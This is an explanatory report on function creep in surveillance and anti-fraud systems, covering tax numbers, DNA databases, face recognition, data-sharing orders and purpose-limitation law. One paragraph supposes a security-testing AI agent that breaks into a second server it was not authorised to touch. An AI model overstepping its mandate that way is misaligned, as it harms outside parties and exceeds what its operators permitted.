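# Function creep in AI systems built for protection and security

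## What function creep is and the forms it takes

Function creep is the gradual expansion of a system or technology beyond its original purposes. The term appears mostly in writing about surveillance, policing and data protection, usually as a criticism. *The Tax File Number Scheme* (Clarke, 1991) describes an early case. In 1988 the Australian government upgraded the number its tax office used to identify taxpayers, and promised to use it only against tax evasion. By August 1990 it had announced that pensioners would have to quote the number too. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) describes a similar case in Denmark, where the police opened a DNA database in 2000 for homicide, sexual assault and a few other serious crimes. By 2004 most of the profiles in it came from burglaries.

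Both are protective systems, meaning systems built to detect or prevent harms such as fraud, crime, illegal entry, abusive content or cyberattack. Neither depended on machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples), though many newer protective systems do. The term "function creep" implies criticism, so this report uses the neutral word "extension" for any new purpose, user, data source, target group or action that someone gives to an existing system. Function creep is an extension that changes what a system is for without anyone openly recognizing and debating the change. People often dispute whether a given extension meets this definition.

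### The parts of a protective system

Most of these systems have the same basic design, whatever they protect against. They collect data, compare it with a list or turn it into a score, apply a threshold, and pass whatever crosses the threshold to someone who acts on it.

Brey (2004), in *Ethical Aspects of Facial Recognition Systems in Public Places*, examined one such system in detail. In June 2001 the police in Tampa, Florida, began running face recognition software on 36 street cameras in an entertainment district. The software, called FaceIt, found faces in the video, analyzed up to eighty points around the nose, cheekbones and eyes, and encoded the result as a "faceprint", a mathematical description of as little as 88 bytes. It compared each faceprint with a watchlist, the list of people a system searches for. Tampa's watchlist held 30,000 images of people with active felony warrants,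 people with past convictions for sexual offenses, missing children and runaway teenagers. The software rated any resemblance from 1 to 10 and sounded an alarm at 8.5 or above. The officer on duty then radioed colleagues in the street, who stopped the person and checked their identity.

Police can change much of what a face recognition system does through its settings. If they lower the match threshold, they stop more people, including more by mistake. If they add debtors or demonstrators to the watchlist, they can use the same cameras to find them without changing the software. The Tampa system was itself an extension, which added face recognition to cameras that had been running without it since 1998.

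Tampa's software did one-to-many matching, which means it searched a whole database to find out who someone was. Police can run this kind of search on a crowd without anyone's consent. One-to-one matching only checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a passport gate compares a traveler's face with their passport photograph. It needs a single reference image instead of a database, and the traveler generally knows about the check. The same engine can do both kinds of matching. Brey found FaceIt in the screen lock of Sony laptops, at a crossing point for the Gaza Strip and in a search for duplicate entries on Mexico's electoral roll. Newer systems typically replace the faceprint with an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model uses to represent an image or text, with similar things getting similar numbers. Comparison and thresholds work much as before.

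Other systems, instead of matching, give people or cases a risk score, a number that ranks them for further checks. A benefits office with 100,000 claims and enough staff to examine 1,000 might score them all and check the top one percent. What a score measures depends on the data behind it, and may differ from what its name suggests. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organization, cites a health risk score that used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need. Because less money was spent on Black patients, they scored as healthier than white patients who were equally sick. Scoring methods are also easily reused in other fields. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes a passage from Mark Andrejevic's book *Infoglut* saying that the techniques that pick out bad credit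 risks, fraud and customers about to change phone company are also used to search for terrorists.

Hash matching software computes a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and looks it up in a list of hashes of known files, such as abuse images that investigators have already identified. The company running the check does not need copies of the images. It also cannot tell from a hash what an image shows, so whoever controls the list controls what the system looks for.

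### Koops's definition

By 1991 "function creep" was common enough for Clarke to call it the popular name for additional uses that accumulate until they change a scheme's purpose. Three decades later, Koops observed in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that hundreds of publications a year relied on the term but none had analyzed it. Koops defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". This definition is dense and is easiest to understand starting from the end.

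A system's **proper activity** is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. *function creep*, an entry in a set of notes on digital ethics, illustrates this with a hammer. Someone could crush a skull with it, but its function is to hit nails. A hammer's function is clear, but in the Australian case several authoritative sources defined what the tax number was for, and their definitions differed. The tax office's brochure of December 1988 said that "only the Tax Office can use your number and only for tax purposes". The statute referred to "taxation law", which an older act defined as any law that the tax commissioner administered, so when the government made the tax office responsible for collecting child maintenance, child maintenance became a tax matter. In June 1990, two months before the government put the enabling bill to parliament, a new brochure said that the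 numbers also helped to prevent social security fraud.

Function creep is **imperceptibly transformative** because the change is one of kind, yet each step looks like a little more of the same. In Koops's terms, the change only looks linear. Each of the Australian steps came with a modest reason. One was that people on unemployment benefit counted as employees for tax purposes. Another was that officials were already checking pensioners' incomes by hand, so automatic checks would merely save clerical work. Clarke judged that together the steps amounted to the Australia Card, the general-purpose identity scheme that the government had withdrawn in 1987 after a public outcry.

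A change can therefore happen "imperceptibly" to the public even when the government announces its steps, as it did with several of these in its budget papers, and even when the people making the change know where it leads. *Just Another Piece of Plastic for your Wallet* (Clarke, 1987) quotes the planners of the Australia Card, who suggested a staged approach in which "only less sensitive data are held in the system initially", with more to follow once the public might accept it. This advice looks deliberate, whereas *‘Code’ and the Slow Erosion of Privacy* (Leenes and Koops, 2005) describes the erosion of privacy by technology as slow and "almost natural".

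That the change is **contestable** follows from the rest of the definition. If nobody has acknowledged that a system has become something else, nobody has debated whether it should, so the change remains open to challenge. In the working paper behind the article, Koops uses this to distinguish function creep from innovation, since the worry is partly about the change itself and partly about the missing discussion. Calling something function creep is therefore a demand for debate, not proof that the change is wrong. Somewhat awkwardly, this definition excludes a harmful extension that lawmakers have fully debated in public, so critics need other grounds for objecting to it.

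Dahl and Sætnan (2009) use the term more broadly in *It all happened so slowly*, a study of police DNA databases. They mean changes in the use of a technology, especially additions, which is closer to what "extension" means here.

### Older ideas behind the concept

Koops places function creep among several older notions about how technology and policy grow. In 1977 the political theorist Langdon Winner described reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. Australia's Department of Social Security seems to have done this. While the government was promoting the Australia Card, the department argued that its own identification methods were good enough and that the card would not materially help it against fraud. A few years later, once the upgraded tax number existed, the department was pressing to use it for purposes far beyond tax.

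A policy spillover occurs when a measure in one field changes what is possible or expected in a neighboring one, as the child maintenance case shows. A ratchet effect occurs when something moves easily in one direction but hardly at all in the other.

Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces how Sweden's surveillance powers widened over decades and were rarely cut back. An act of the early 1970s let the authorities tap the phones of suspected members of terrorist organizations whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not. It usually covered no more than three people a year. In 1988 a parliamentary committee considered widening the act and declared further exceptions "out of the question". In 2007 the government widened preventive surveillance anyway, and cited the old act as evidence that the new powers were not unprecedented.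 A 2012 law gave the police and other agencies access to records of past calls and phone locations, which they could authorize themselves. The one reversal came in 2019, when prosecutors took over the power to authorize this access after a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.

Bøge and Lauritsen argue that systems grow because people extend them, although ideas like these can make it sound as if systems grow by themselves. Their Danish material is good evidence. The database law did not let the police register burglars, but in the autumn of 2000 officers on the island of Bornholm, facing what they called an epidemic of burglaries, noticed that it did let them register unidentified DNA from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could draw a profile from saliva on the cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles that burglars tended to leave behind. The officers collected this litter, had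 the profiles stored, and compared them with a blood sample whenever they charged someone with burglary. One early match led to 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and in 2005 parliament changed the law to let the police register burglars by name. At every step, someone extended the database to solve a problem, and it would have stayed as it was if they had not.

### Five forms of extension

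Kornweitz gives a small example that can serve for all five forms: a system that controls workers' access to company grounds.

Suppose the gate records each badge that passes, and the company starts using those records to track attendance. This **new purpose** requires no new equipment or data. Kornweitz notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, such a system might also come to check whether workers wore masks and kept their distance. A badge reader cannot do that, so the company would have to add cameras and image recognition. The system would then collect **new data** as well as serve another purpose.

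The rest of the example is hypothetical but plausible. The company lets its insurer or the local police consult the log, which adds **new users**. It then begins to enroll delivery drivers and visitors, a **new target group** who never signed an employment contract. Finally, it connects the gate to the payroll, so that a late arrival, which used to be only recorded, now leads to a pay deduction. This **new action** may well be the change that hurts the worker, even though it doesn't alter the data, the users or the people covered.

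Real systems tend to change in several of these ways at once. Denmark's database took in new data from cigarette butts, then a new target group when parliament extended it to people charged with most crimes that carry a prison sentence. It is also acquiring new users. Under the Prüm Treaty, which seven European countries agreed in 2005, each country's police can send a DNA profile to another's database and get an automatic "hit" or "no hit" within 15 minutes. That extension went slowly because national databases ran on incompatible software and several governments struggled to win majorities for it. In Australia, the important change was in the action taken when a person withheld the tax number. At first, the person merely paid tax at the marginal rate. After amendments in late 1989, a jobless person who withheld it got no benefit.

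Distinguishing the forms matters because a safeguard against one may not prevent another. A list of authorized users does not stop those users from using the system for a new purpose. A law that limits the system's purpose to "preventing crime" still lets the police add people to the watchlist.

Some changes fall outside this scheme. Naarttijärvi, in the Verfassungsblog essay, describes "safeguard rollbacks", in which the purpose stays the same but the protections around it weaken. Sweden's 2007 law at first required particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found this requirement hard to meet in practice, and in 2015 a "significant risk" became enough. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses "drift" for a system that keeps its overall role but shifts in emphasis, in this case between supporting people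 and controlling them. Neither change is strictly an extension, but the people affected might not notice the difference.

### Misuse, open decisions and runaway agents

A clerk who looks up a former partner's address has abused a system without changing what it is for. Clarke expected this kind of abuse to be common with the Australia Card register, which thousands of clerks could have opened on more than two thousand terminals. The usual remedy is an audit log that records who searched, when, for what and for what stated reason, and a supervisor who reads it. Function creep is harder to catch that way, because the people doing it generally have permission. The Bornholm officers broke no rule, and a supervisor reading a log of their searches would have seen police using a police database to solve crimes.

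Koops does not count an openly debated change of mandate as function creep, but a vote alone does not make a change openly debated. Tampa's city council approved the face recognition system in May 2001 without a public hearing, and some members later said they had not realized what they were voting for. In June, after a hearing, the council voted again and split three to three, and the mayor broke the tie in favor. The first decision was formally valid but left the change about as contestable as before. After the second, opponents could still think the system was a bad idea, but they could hardly say it had been introduced without their noticing.

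AI agents, programs that receive a goal and choose their own steps toward it, can also exceed their mandate. A company might tell an agent to look for security holes in one server, and the agent might then break into a second server that belongs to somebody else. This is not function creep as Koops defines it, because the agent's proper activity has not changed. No official has reinterpreted a statute, and no manager has found a new use for old data. It still belongs to the same subject because the agent has taken a protective system beyond its mandate, and the owner of the second server had no more say than the Australian pensioners did.

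### Where the views divide

Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as a deviation, arguing that algorithmic systems are made to be repurposed. Calling each new use an anomaly falsely implies that someone controlled the old one, and it hides the question of who decided what the proper purpose was. This seems right about a product like FaceIt, which its maker sold for both laptops and border crossings. It is less convincing about the tax number, because the government made specific promises to get a law passed. People who relied on those promises still have a complaint, even if such promises often fail.

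In Kornweitz's summary, Koops proposes a modest remedy, which is to assess a system regularly, discuss possible creep, and, where it has occurred, either justify the change or make it more acceptable. But someone must be required to hold that discussion and have the power to reject the change.

One response to function creep is to permit new uses wherever they do enough good, since a tool that already exists may prevent harm at little extra expense. Another is to restrict each system by law, mainly through purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. Lawmakers can also add a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless they renew it. Engineers can try to design a system so that it cannot be put to new uses, and a supplier can forbid them in its usage policy, the terms that limit what customers may do with a product.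 A final option is not to build the system, on the ground that once it exists, none of these limits will hold against a government or company that badly wants a new use.

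## The case for giving protective systems new tasks

Officials who want to extend a protective system usually point to a harm that the government could have prevented with information it already had. The best-known version of this argument comes from the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### Separated records and lost lives

The commission blamed the government's failure to connect its clues mainly on "human or systemic resistance to sharing information". It said customs and immigration databases could help against terrorism, although few people thought of them as intelligence.

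One of its examples concerns Nawaf al Hazmi, who later became one of the hijackers. In January 2000 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had information that would have helped identify him. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did. In other episodes, information traveled only through restricted channels, or someone asked for it and the agency holding it could not share it.

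The commission traced these failures to the "need to know" rule, under which officials must show that they need a record before they see it. The rule works only if someone can predict who will need what, and an analyst who does not know a clue exists will not request it. Incentives made the problem worse, because officials risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing too much and nothing for sharing too little. The commission wanted agencies to stop behaving like owners of their data and "to repay the taxpayers' investment by making that information available".

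Congress adopted much of this within months. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a 2004 law created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, and required a program for exchanging terrorism-related information, which became the Information Sharing Environment. Kshemendra Paul, who later managed that program, told Congress in 2010 that gaps remained. His evidence included a shooting at the Fort Hood military base and two failed bomb attacks, one of them in Times Square, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In *On 9/11's 25th anniversary, modernizing government starts with remembering our past*, Paul (2026) still argues that agencies struggle to share information, and now adds that the post-9/11 reforms could help them build the data infrastructure that AI needs.

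The commission did not estimate how many lives wider sharing would save, and it is hard to see how it could have. The al Hazmi case is good evidence that useful information went unused, but weaker evidence that the rules were at fault, because the information was available to anyone who asked. Attorney General John Ashcroft had testified that Justice Department memoranda from 1995 explained the failure to share threat information in the summer of 2001. A monograph by the commission's own staff, which the Federation of American Scientists described after its declassification, rejected that explanation as an oversimplification.

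### Separated records and lost money

In March 2025 President Trump made the same argument about fraud. His Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, told agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems to find waste, fraud and abuse. Agency heads had 30 days to rescind or modify any guidance that hindered this access. The order also demanded "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money, including data in third-party databases. That clause does not repeat the limit to fraud and waste, though the order's opening section mentions fraud as a reason for sharing data.

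The White House fact sheet for the order, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), attributes overpayments and fraud to "decades of restricted data access" and cites $236 billion of improper payments in fiscal year 2023. This figure is an estimate of losses and errors, and nobody used it to work out how much data sharing would save.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had explained the figure nine months earlier. Agencies check a sample of payments and project the error rate onto the whole program. They must treat a payment as improper if they cannot document it, so about $45 billion of the total may include correct payments. Another $11.5 billion consisted of underpayments. GAO's *Improper Payments* also warns that the total is not an estimate of fraud. GAO separately estimates fraud at $233 billion to $521 billion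 a year, extrapolating from proven and suspected cases.

The same GAO report breaks the total down by cause. Agencies attributed about $15 billion, or 6.5 percent, to an inability to access the data they needed to check a payment, and about $148 billion, or 63 percent, to a failure to access data that was available to them. The year before, in GAO's *Improper Payments* for fiscal 2022, the shares were 14.5 and 58.8 percent. In both years, lack of access explained a fairly small part of the problem, and the more common cause, as with al Hazmi, was that nobody looked.

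Although $236 billion is the wrong estimate of the benefits of opening databases, there is still a case for opening them. Automatic matching could also reduce failures to check records, since it doesn't depend on a busy clerk remembering to do so. And some barriers to getting data are real. The Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that it could not even estimate improper payments in the main cash aid program for poor families, because it had no authority to obtain the necessary information.

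### A benefit that someone measured

A much smaller extension offers better evidence. The Social Security Administration keeps a file of people who have died, with their names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth and death, so that it can stop their benefits. The Treasury Department runs Do Not Pay, a service that agencies use to check payments against several databases. Basic matching like this needs no machine learning. Social Security officials believed that the law barred them from sharing the death records that states supply, so for years Do Not Pay had only the public version of the file, which leaves those records out. Congress then authorized a three-year trial of sharing the full file, which began in December 2023.

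According to GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026), Treasury calculated that in 2024 the full file helped it prevent, identify or recover $113.5 million in improper payments, at a cost of $4.6 million. It based the calculation on payments that agencies had confirmed as improper, the results of its own analytics projects and feedback from agencies. The calculation is Treasury's own, and it is generous to include payments that were only identified, since finding an improper payment doesn't bring the money back. The cost figure covers only Treasury's spending. Social Security paid the states $23.8 million for death records that year, partly for its own use. Even if all of that were counted as a cost of the trial, the reported benefit would be about four times the total cost.

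Treasury's projection of $337 million in net benefits over three years is less solid, because it assumes that benefits grow by 5 percent a year. The $113.5 million is less than 0.1 percent of the $162 billion in improper payments that agencies reported for fiscal 2024. The extension clearly seems worth having, but its results are no reason to expect hundreds of billions from other databases.

By July 2026 Treasury was using the file to screen payments across the government before they went out. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Successfully Implements New Safeguard to Stop Payments to Deceased Individuals* reports that Treasury had screened 885 million payments and flagged about 4,900 of them, or roughly one in 180,000, worth $99 million in total. Treasury returned the flagged payments to the agencies for review, so the final saving depends on how many of the flags were correct. Citizens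 Against Government Waste's *Treasury Buries Payments to the Deceased* nevertheless counts the whole $99 million as stopped payments to dead people.

The death file also illustrates the argument that reusing data may intrude less than collecting it again. A government could require every pensioner to prove each year that they were still alive, but matching their names against the file makes this unnecessary. Matching also exposes little data, because an agency submits a list of names and Treasury tells it which ones match without handing over the file.

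The comparison works only if the government would otherwise have collected the data. If collecting it would have been too expensive or too unpopular, reuse adds an intrusion without replacing one. Treasury measured money, not intrusion, so the claim that reuse is less intrusive remains an assertion, though a plausible one for death records. A false match can still stop a living person's pension, which is why the paying agency's review matters.

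### The right of elected governments to change their minds

Lawmakers decide what public systems are for, and on this view they may later change that decision. Otherwise the voters of 1988 would bind today's voters, who may face different dangers and can vote out a government that goes too far. An official who refuses a new use because the original lawmakers did not foresee it is putting the earlier majority's decision ahead of the current majority's wishes.

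The death file is also the best example for this argument. Social Security officials declined to share it on legal grounds, and Congress changed the law instead of leaving them to reinterpret it. The trial had an end date, which worked as a sunset clause, and Treasury had published its first-year results before lawmakers voted to make the access permanent in early 2026. Sponsors came from both parties, according to *Wyden Celebrates End of Government Payouts to Deceased Americans*, from Senator Wyden's office. Senator Maggie Hassan, a cosponsor, explained the reason in a statement from her office, citing the government's responsibility "to be a good steward of taxpayer dollars".

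The 2025 executive order has a weaker claim to democratic authority. Voters had elected the president, and he may direct his own agencies, but Congress did not vote on the order, and he could act only "to the maximum extent consistent with law". A vote in Congress would not settle everything either. *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that many Democrats opposed a later anti-fraud bill because they feared privacy risks and more political influence over inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs. If they were right, the same majority that approves a new use can weaken those meant to supervise it. Some of the people affected have no vote at all, such as the asylum seekers in Eurodac, the EU fingerprint database that lawmakers have repeatedly expanded.

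### Loaded words

Supporters of an extension can fairly complain that the word "creep" makes a change sound sly and unwelcome before anyone has looked at what the change does. If critics had called the death-file trial function creep, they would have put its supporters on the defensive over a measure that was debated, temporary and apparently useful. This argument is about who should bear the burden of proof, so no figure could support it.

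Koops replies that the term "function creep" is a demand for debate. This is true of the term as he defines it, but probably too hopeful about how people ordinarily use it. Kornweitz, in the AI Now Institute essay, dislikes the term as the supporters do but does not share their optimism, and says we should expect some new uses to infringe rights.

The word "silo" isn't neutral either. It makes the separation of databases sound like a bureaucratic accident. The order's stated aim of removing "unnecessary barriers" also implies that someone has already worked out which barriers are necessary. Trump told agencies to review, among other things, their system of records notices, which are public statements of what a database contains and who may use it. Some of those notices may be obsolete, but others are the only place where a citizen could learn that a system's purpose had changed.

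### Supervision and its record

Few serious advocates of sharing want it without controls. The 9/11 Commission proposed that agencies keep their own databases but make them searchable by others, with limits on who could open which data. Reports would begin with the parts safest to share. Anyone who wanted more would query the network, which would grant or refuse access under set rules and keep an audit trail. The commission also wanted guidelines that would "simultaneously empower and constrain officials".

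It drew on a design by a task force of the Markle Foundation, a nonprofit. Dempsey (2004) spoke for that task force in *Moving from 'Need to Know' to 'Need to Share'* and discussed privacy and due process guidelines, internal oversight and the need for congressional oversight. Flock Safety, which sells license plate readers to American police, likewise points to its audit logs when it defends its network. The 2025 order is an exception because it requires compliance with existing law but adds no duty to log or audit the access it opens.

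If these advocates are right, supervised extensions should bring measurable benefits, and abuses should be rare and come to light. The death file supports the first prediction, but there is less support for the second in the case of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team Trump set up in January 2025 to cut federal spending.

GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found that in January and February 2025 one DOGE employee had access to three of the systems through which Treasury makes most federal payments. The employee could view, copy and print data, and Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Worker Got Treasury Payment Data Without Security Checks* adds that Treasury mistakenly gave this person temporary power to change and delete it. MeriTalk reports that Treasury's payments bureau had implemented five of the 14 controls GAO examined. The bureau had not set its systems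 to block unencrypted payment information, and the employee improperly sent some outside the bureau.

The breach happened before the March order, so it is weak evidence of the order's effects, but it does test whether written rules amount to supervision. Auditors caught it, though they published their findings more than a year later. Elsewhere, auditors were able to establish less. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that a GAO review of six agencies could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access or whether it had followed security rules. Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate. Under those conditions, a low count of abuses would not show that abuse was rare, because auditors may have been unable to look for it.

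### The earlier promise

The main objection to giving these systems new tasks is that people gave their data under a different promise. This objection would stand even if supervision worked perfectly. Australians supplied their tax file numbers after the tax office told them nobody else could use the numbers. The watchdog group POGO argues that the 2025 order serves deportation at the expense of privacy, and the US government has since given tax data to immigration officers.

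Supporters can reply that most people never made a bargain with the state. The law requires them to file a tax return and determines who may see it, and that law can change. Supporters might add that honest claimants lose nothing when another agency checks their claims, while the taxpayers who paid for the records gain.

The first half of this reply is weaker than it looks, because someone who cannot refuse to hand over information has only the promise to protect them, which seems a reason to take the promise more seriously. The second half works well for death records, since no one has a fair claim to keep receiving a dead relative's pension. But it fails for an immigrant without legal status who filed accurate tax returns because the government had said it would keep them confidential, and who loses a great deal despite having been honest.

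Broken promises can also damage the original system. If people expect the tax office to pass on what they tell it, some will stop filing or give a false address, and the office will collect less tax. Anyone who claims a benefit from reuse should subtract that loss. Because dead people do not change their behavior, Treasury could safely ignore the loss when it assessed the death file.

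## The case for binding each system to a stated purpose by law

An immigrant who files an honest tax return because the government promised confidentiality is safer if a court can enforce the promise. Data protection authorities, many privacy lawyers and some judges would apply the same reasoning to every protective system. They accept that agencies will find new uses for the data they hold, but they want each new use to pass a legal test that someone outside the agency can enforce.

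The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) sets out this view in detail. The Working Party was an advisory body of European data protection authorities. It conceded that data collected for one purpose can be "genuinely useful" for others, but defended purpose limitation as a check on "mission creep", another name for function creep.

### Why write the purpose down

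The Working Party argued that a clear purpose makes an organization predictable. People who know what an office will do with their data can correct a mistake, object or, where they have a choice, go elsewhere. It also pointed out that most other data protection rules depend on the purpose. Nobody can judge whether an office holds too much data, or has kept it too long, without knowing what the data is for. A benefits office needs a claimant's income figures for as long as it might have to check the claim, but if its purpose were "government business", it could keep all its data indefinitely.

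This argument holds even if officials are honest. The Danish officers who stored burglars' DNA were trying to solve burglaries, and they did solve some. But an official with a pressing problem is badly placed to weigh it against a promise that someone else made years earlier. Fixing the purpose by law moves the decision about a new use to a legislature, regulator or court, ideally before that use begins. Supervisors also need a written purpose when they check how a system is used. An audit log may record that an officer searched a database for "an investigation", but a supervisor can only tell whether that was a proper reason by comparing it with the system's stated purpose.

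Notice is the weaker half of the argument, because few people read privacy notices and a claimant who dislikes one can't take the claim to a different benefits office. The notice may matter more as evidence. The Article 29 Working Party noted that a written purpose gives people proof of what an organization originally intended, which they can compare with what it does later.

### The European compatibility test

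The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, applies to most organizations in Europe. Article 5(1)(b) requires them to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". The Working Party reads the double negative as deliberate, meaning that a new purpose is not unlawful just because it is new.

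An organization that wants to reuse data under Article 6(4) first checks whether the person has consented or a law provides for the new use. Not every law will do. It must be a necessary and proportionate way of protecting one of the public interests listed in Article 23, such as public security. If the law also restricts people's data protection rights, it must specify, where relevant, the purposes, the kinds of data and the scope of the restriction. Without consent or such a law, the organization has to weigh at least five factors:

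- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, with extra caution for matters such as health, ethnicity, biometrics and criminal records
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes

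No formula combines these factors, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another. The Working Party, applying an older directive with the same basic rule, gave the example of electricity meters that send detailed readings to the network operator. Analyzing the readings to find customers who tamper with their meters is probably compatible, because customers expect a supplier to look for theft and the operator in the example had consulted regulators and set up a procedure for correcting wrong results. A police search of the same readings for indoor cannabis farms is incompatible. Either use can lead to prosecution, but the police search has little to do with supplying electricity.

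In another, borderline example, a local housing department wants the list of people receiving housing grants, because several claims from one address may point to an overcrowded house without fire precautions. The purposes differ and tenants would not expect their data to be used this way, but the check might save their lives. The Working Party suggested telling applicants about the fire rules and giving them time to comply before passing on their data. Here the test would allow the new use of the data but change how it is introduced.

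The organization carries out the assessment itself, which is a weakness because it usually wants the answer to be yes. With some exceptions, it must also tell people about the new purpose before using their data for it, so that they or a regulator can object. An early draft of the GDPR would have let organizations use data for incompatible purposes on almost any new legal ground. The Working Party opposed this, and the final text allows such use only with consent or a qualifying law.

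### Police files and human rights

The GDPR does not cover police work. *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, repeats the ban on incompatible uses but is more lenient about changes from one policing purpose to another. Article 4(2) allows the police to make such a change if a law authorizes it and the new use is necessary and proportionate, and they do not have to weigh the five factors. Any use outside policing also needs a law, and the GDPR then generally applies to it. National laws must specify at least the objectives, the data and the purposes of the processing. The police may process biometric data only where "strictly necessary".

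The directive's protection therefore depends on the quality of each country's police law. *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, 2026) examined Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia. It found that many of the laws lacked specific conditions and that some were hard for the public to find. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, commissioned the study, and most of the research dates from 2023 and 2024. The report also describes how, in 2020, the French group La Quadrature du Net stopped the Paris police from filming protests with drones because no law provided for it. The French parliament passed such a law in 2022. The directive seems to restrain police better when they have no law to rely on than when they have a vague one.

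People can also use human rights law to challenge the law itself. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a government may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law" and where "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed interest, such as public safety. Judges also ask whether the law is clear enough for people to foresee its effects and whether the harm is proportionate to the benefit. A government will struggle to show necessity if a less intrusive measure would work.

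Courts can use this test to strike down even a law passed by elected politicians. In 2006 the EU required telephone companies to keep records of their customers' calls for use against serious crime. The Working Party considered this a clear case of incompatible reuse, which could stand only if the law was necessary and proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the law under the EU's charter of rights, partly because it covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to crime. The same court has since narrowed the use of airline passenger data, and in 2020 a Dutch court relied on Article 8 to stop SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud.

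### The American Privacy Act

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after several years of hearings about government computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025) explains that a federal agency may not disclose a person's record without written consent unless one of 13 exceptions applies. The act covers records that staff look up by name or another personal identifier, and agencies must publish a system of records notice for each collection.

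One exception lets an agency's own staff see records they need for their work. Another, for "routine uses", lets the agency share records with outsiders if the new use is "compatible with the purpose" of collection and appears in the published notice. *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026) divides routine uses into three groups. Some are essential to the original program, as when an agency gives a contractor the data it needs to run the payroll. Some protect the program's integrity, as when Medicare, the health insurance program for older people, sends records to prosecutors in a fraud case. The rest are disclosures that Congress has ordered in a later law, and its decision replaces the compatibility test.

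The American statute and the GDPR both use the word "compatible", but the American statute lists no factors for judging compatibility, and each agency drafts its own notices. According to the World Privacy Forum's *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud*, the standard "did not effectively limit disclosures". The act at least requires an agency to publish a new routine use 30 days before relying on it, so opponents can find it.

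In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, the automated comparison of databases. Ortiz, in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*, describes the aim as more administrative control and oversight. The rules mainly cover matches used to run federal benefit programs. The agencies involved must sign an agreement stating the purpose and legal authority for the match, and it normally expires within 18 months unless they renew it. Before cutting a benefit, they must verify the match independently and give the person a chance to contest it.

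Enforcement is the act's biggest weakness. People can sue over an unlawful disclosure and recover at least $1,000 if it was intentional or willful and caused them actual damage, but the act does not let a court order the agency to stop. Groups that tried to keep DOGE out of federal databases therefore mostly sued under a different statute, the Administrative Procedure Act. By September 2025, courts had reached conflicting preliminary decisions. One appeals panel doubted that the plaintiffs could show that DOGE staff had no need for the records, given the staff's "broad and open-ended" responsibilities. On that reasoning, a government can widen access to a database by defining staff responsibilities more vaguely. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (Trahan, 2026) cites DOGE's access to personal data as the reason for a congressional effort to reform the act.

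### The AI Act and national security

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves, whereas data protection law governs what people do with personal data. Much of the Act depends on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider, usually the developer, specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The same face matching engine can therefore fall under different rules. One-to-one matching at a passport gate is not a high-risk use, but one-to-many matching in a crowd generally is. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

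Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to anyone who gives a high-risk system a purpose that its original assessment did not cover. A public body therefore can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that it bought the software for a harmless purpose.

The act also bans some purposes. Nobody may use AI to predict, from profiling or personality traits alone, that a person will commit a crime, or to build a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The police may use live face recognition in public places only in listed situations, such as a search for a kidnapping victim. These bans have applied since February 2025. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists two more that start on December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images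 of people without their consent and AI systems that generate material depicting child sexual abuse.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, from December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. Until then, a public body that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on few new duties. Even afterwards, outsiders will find it hard to check the purposes of police and migration systems, because the act puts their details in a non-public database, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues point out.

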